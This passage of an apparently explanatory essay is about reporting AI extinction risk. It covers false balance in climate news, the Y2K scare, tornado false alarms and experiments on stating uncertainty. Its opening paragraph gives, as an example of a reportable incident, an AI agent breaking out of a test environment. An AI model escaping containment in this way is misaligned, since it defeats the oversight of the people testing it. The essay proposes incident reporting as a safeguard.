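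A Torino scale for p(doom) would make guesses look official. A scale for incidents is more realistic because it wouldn't need an agreed probability. Companies and governments could decide in advance that some incidents, such as an AI agent breaking out of a test environment, must be reported to a regulator within a day and to the public within a week. Reporters could then judge how serious an incident was by a standard set before it happened.

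### Climate change and false balance

False balance means giving two positions equal space when the evidence or expert opinion is unequal. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, measured it in American coverage of global warming. They randomly sampled 636 news articles published between 1988 and 2002 in four leading newspapers, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. Of these, 340 dealt with whether human activity was warming the planet, and more than half of those 340 gave roughly equal attention to the view that it was and the view that natural variation explained all the warming.

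*Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) updated the study with 17 newspapers or groups of newspapers in five English-speaking countries. The sample contained 2,662 articles that took a position on the cause of climate change.

| How articles explained the warming | Boykoff and Boykoff, 1988–2002 | McAllister and colleagues, 2005–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Human activity alone | 5.9% | 0.1% |
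| Mostly human activity | 35.3% | 90.0% |
| Equal weight to both views | 52.6% | 5.6% |
| Mostly doubt about human activity | 6.2% | 4.2% |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable. The newer study covers more countries, includes letters and editorials, and uses slightly different categories. Scientists also became more confident during the years the earlier study covers, so an even-handed article from 1989 was less misleading than one from 2002. But these differences can't easily explain a fall from 53% to 6%. McAllister and colleagues found lower accuracy in some conservative papers, including the Daily Mail and Canada's National Post. They also noticed that other researchers were still using the 2004 figures as evidence about current coverage.

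Boykoff and Boykoff also treated balance as bias in articles about what governments should do. The blog Inkstain (2008) objected that this confuses what the science has found with what ought to be done. The objection is right, and it applies to AI too. Scientists can measure whether AI is improving, but whether to slow it down depends partly on what people value, so an article on that question should include people who disagree.

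False balance still occurs in coverage of other subjects. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a medical review, found that news outlets covering a September 2025 announcement about the painkiller presented the US president's warnings and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid.

Balanced articles may be one reason people underestimate how much scientists agree. About 97% of publishing climate scientists think humans are causing global warming, but the public's estimates of that share range from 57% to 67%, according to *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*. One remedy is to present both sides and say how many experts hold each view. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* describes this approach, in which journalists find out which view most of the evidence and experts support and tell their audience.

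Experiments have produced mixed results on how well this works. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion*, gave people a complete count of how a panel of experts had voted. The experts were film critics in one study and economists in others. Some participants also read one comment from each side, and Koehler told them how he had chosen the comments. Although they had all the information they needed to ignore the pairing, these participants saw less agreement among the experts than those who saw only the count. They were also worse at distinguishing issues on which experts mostly agreed from issues that divided them, and less likely to think that experts agreed enough to guide government policy.

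Three experiments on climate change by Imundo and Rapp (2021) had more encouraging results. Reading a contrarian's argument lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when they also read the mainstream view, and whether or not the contrarian had relevant expertise. But the effect vanished when participants then read a statement about what most experts think, and some of their estimates rose. David Rapp told Northwestern University (2022) that if readers get a reminder of the consensus from journalists, "they take that up and they use it".

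The order may explain the difference. Imundo's participants read about the consensus after the contrarian argument, while Koehler's saw the numbers in a table next to two lively comments. A plain sentence may also be easier to use than a table. Until someone tests these explanations directly, the safest choice for a reporter is to state the weight of opinion in words after quoting the dissenter.

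For AI, though, journalists have no 97% consensus to report. The specialists in Field's survey were divided over whether people overstate catastrophic risks, so an article that gives space to both views describes a real disagreement. The more likely error is to quote only the extremes. Koehler suggests that people who see two opposed opinions may move towards the midpoint. A reader who sees Roman Yampolskiy's 99% next to Yann LeCun's zero might settle on about 50%, although the median AI expert in the 2022 persuasion tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3%. Such an article would look balanced but omit the range where many experts' estimates fall.

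### The disaster that didn't happen in 2000

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so engineers feared the programs would read "00" as 1900 and fail on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies around the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars on checks and repairs. The day passed with few serious problems, and many people decided the experts had exaggerated.

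A quiet day was very weak evidence for that. Suppose someone had thought beforehand that the danger was as likely to be real as not. If it was real, the repairs had a 90% chance of preventing a visible disaster. If it wasn't, no disaster was possible. After a quiet New Year, the chance that the danger had been real is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.47

or 47%, hardly lower than before. The more reliable the repairs, the less anyone could learn from the fact that nothing happened.

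Systems that nobody had repaired provide better evidence. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer that still had the Y2K fault miscalculated pregnant women's ages for months, and more than 150 women received incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But the economist John Quiggin pointed out in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that countries and organisations that had done little to prepare mostly avoided serious trouble, and concluded that much of the money was wasted. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries relied less on computers and benefited from corrected software that others had paid for. Both sides could be right if repairing the systems used by banks and power grids was worth the money but checking thousands of harmless devices was not.

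The year 2000 problem was much easier to deal with than AI risk. Engineers understood the cause and knew how to fix it, and they could set a test computer's clock forward to see what broke. There was also a date after which everyone could stop worrying. If AI companies slow down and no catastrophe follows, critics will say the danger was imaginary, supporters will say caution worked, and no date will settle the argument. Reporters can inform that argument by looking for cases like the Sheffield computer, such as a company that skipped a precaution its rivals took, or a safety test that caught a dangerous fault just before release.

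### How much do false alarms cost?

Even an excellent warning system will produce many false alarms if the danger is serious enough. Suppose failing to warn people about a tornado does nine times as much harm as a false alarm. Forecasters should then issue a warning whenever the chance of a tornado is above 10%, and about nine in ten of the warnings they issue near that threshold will be false. In the United States, roughly three in four tornado warnings are false alarms.

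Critics of AI warnings also worry that people who have heard several false alarms may ignore the next warning. Tornadoes are a good way to test this, because warnings are frequent and officials record the casualties. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They compared places with different shares of false alarms among recent warnings, allowing for other things that affect casualties, such as the tornado's strength. When the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more.

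Later surveys disagree about whether false alarms make people less likely to respond to warnings. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. But people's impressions of how often warnings were false had no relation to the true figure for their county, which is hard to explain if false alarms change behaviour by reducing trust. In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's record of false alarms didn't predict whether people said they would take shelter. People who believed false alarms were common were more likely to say they would.

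These surveys rely on people's accounts of their own behaviour. Simmons and Sutter instead counted deaths and injuries, but they couldn't observe whether the victims had ignored a warning. False tornado alarms may well lead to some deaths, but the evidence is too mixed to show that each one reliably makes people stop heeding warnings.

It is harder still to apply these results to AI. A tornado warning expires in less than an hour, tells people to do something cheap, and comes from one official source with a long record. Warnings about AI come from many people who disagree, and most of them have no clear moment at which they turn out to be false. Someone who gives a danger a 10% chance is also saying that it probably won't happen. If ten unrelated dangers each have a 10% chance, the chance that none of them happens is

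0.9<sup>10</sup> = 0.35

or 35%. A forecaster could give ten accurate warnings and still have about a one in three chance of seeing nothing happen.

Readers are unlikely to make that allowance unless reporters help them. Many people heard in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone by 2030. If humanity survives to 2031, they may conclude that the experts were wrong, even though Evan Hubinger expected that outcome. Leaving the probability out of a headline makes the warning more exciting, but it will make the experts look foolish later. Reporters can reduce this problem by writing that the person giving the warning thinks humanity will probably survive.

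### Reporting practices with evidence behind them

Some reporters avoid stating uncertainty because they think it will make readers trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). Participants read a figure on a subject such as unemployment, presented alone, with a numerical range around it, or with a sentence saying that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

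People who had seen a range correctly regarded the figure as less certain. Their trust in the number fell only slightly, and their trust in its source hardly changed. A vague sentence about the uncertainty reduced trust more than the range did. One of the experiments, run in a real article on the BBC News website, had similar results, so the finding isn't confined to people who know they are taking part in a study.

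Such a range describes how precisely statisticians have measured something. The uncertainty about AI is deeper, because experts disagree about whether the estimates have any sound basis. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022) studied this deeper kind in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, which reports three experiments with 6,489 people. Participants trusted information less and were less willing to use it when they learned that the evidence behind it was of low or uncertain quality. So a reporter who accurately describes an extinction estimate as a personal judgement should expect readers to rely on it less, which is good because the evidence is weak.

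The table applies four practices to an article about Hubinger's estimate.

| Practice | Evidence for it | In an article about Hubinger |
|---|---|---|
| Give a range and say where each figure comes from | Randomised experiments by van der Bles and colleagues | Print his figure of over 10% within a decade, with the 2022 tournament's medians of 3% (AI experts) and 0.38% (superforecasters) by 2100 |
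| Explain what would change the estimate | The handling of 2024 YR4, but no experiment | Ask him which test result would halve his estimate and which would double it |
| Publish the forecaster's record | Forecasting research on ordinary events, but none on extinction | Report what he predicted about AI in earlier years and what happened |
| Say what readers or governments can do | Experiments on fear appeals, mostly about health | Name a safety rule that legislators are considering and say when they will vote |

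The figures in the first row cover different periods, which the article should make clear. Narayanan and Kapoor showed that we can't tell from a record of past forecasts whether a forecaster exaggerates the risk of rare disasters, so such records have limited value here. Publishing them could still discourage people from making confident predictions and then quietly forgetting them.

Asking forecasters what would change their estimates has the least experimental support, but it takes only one interview question. The answer is useful even if the estimate is a guess. A forecaster might name a test result that the reporter can check next year, or say that nothing would change the estimate, which shows readers that it depends little on evidence.

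The asteroid coverage also suggests reporting a falling estimate as prominently as a rising one. On 25 February 2025, news outlets around the world announced that 2024 YR4 was no longer a threat. AI forecasters sometimes lower their estimates too, and a newspaper that put the original figure on its front page should tell the same readers when that happens.
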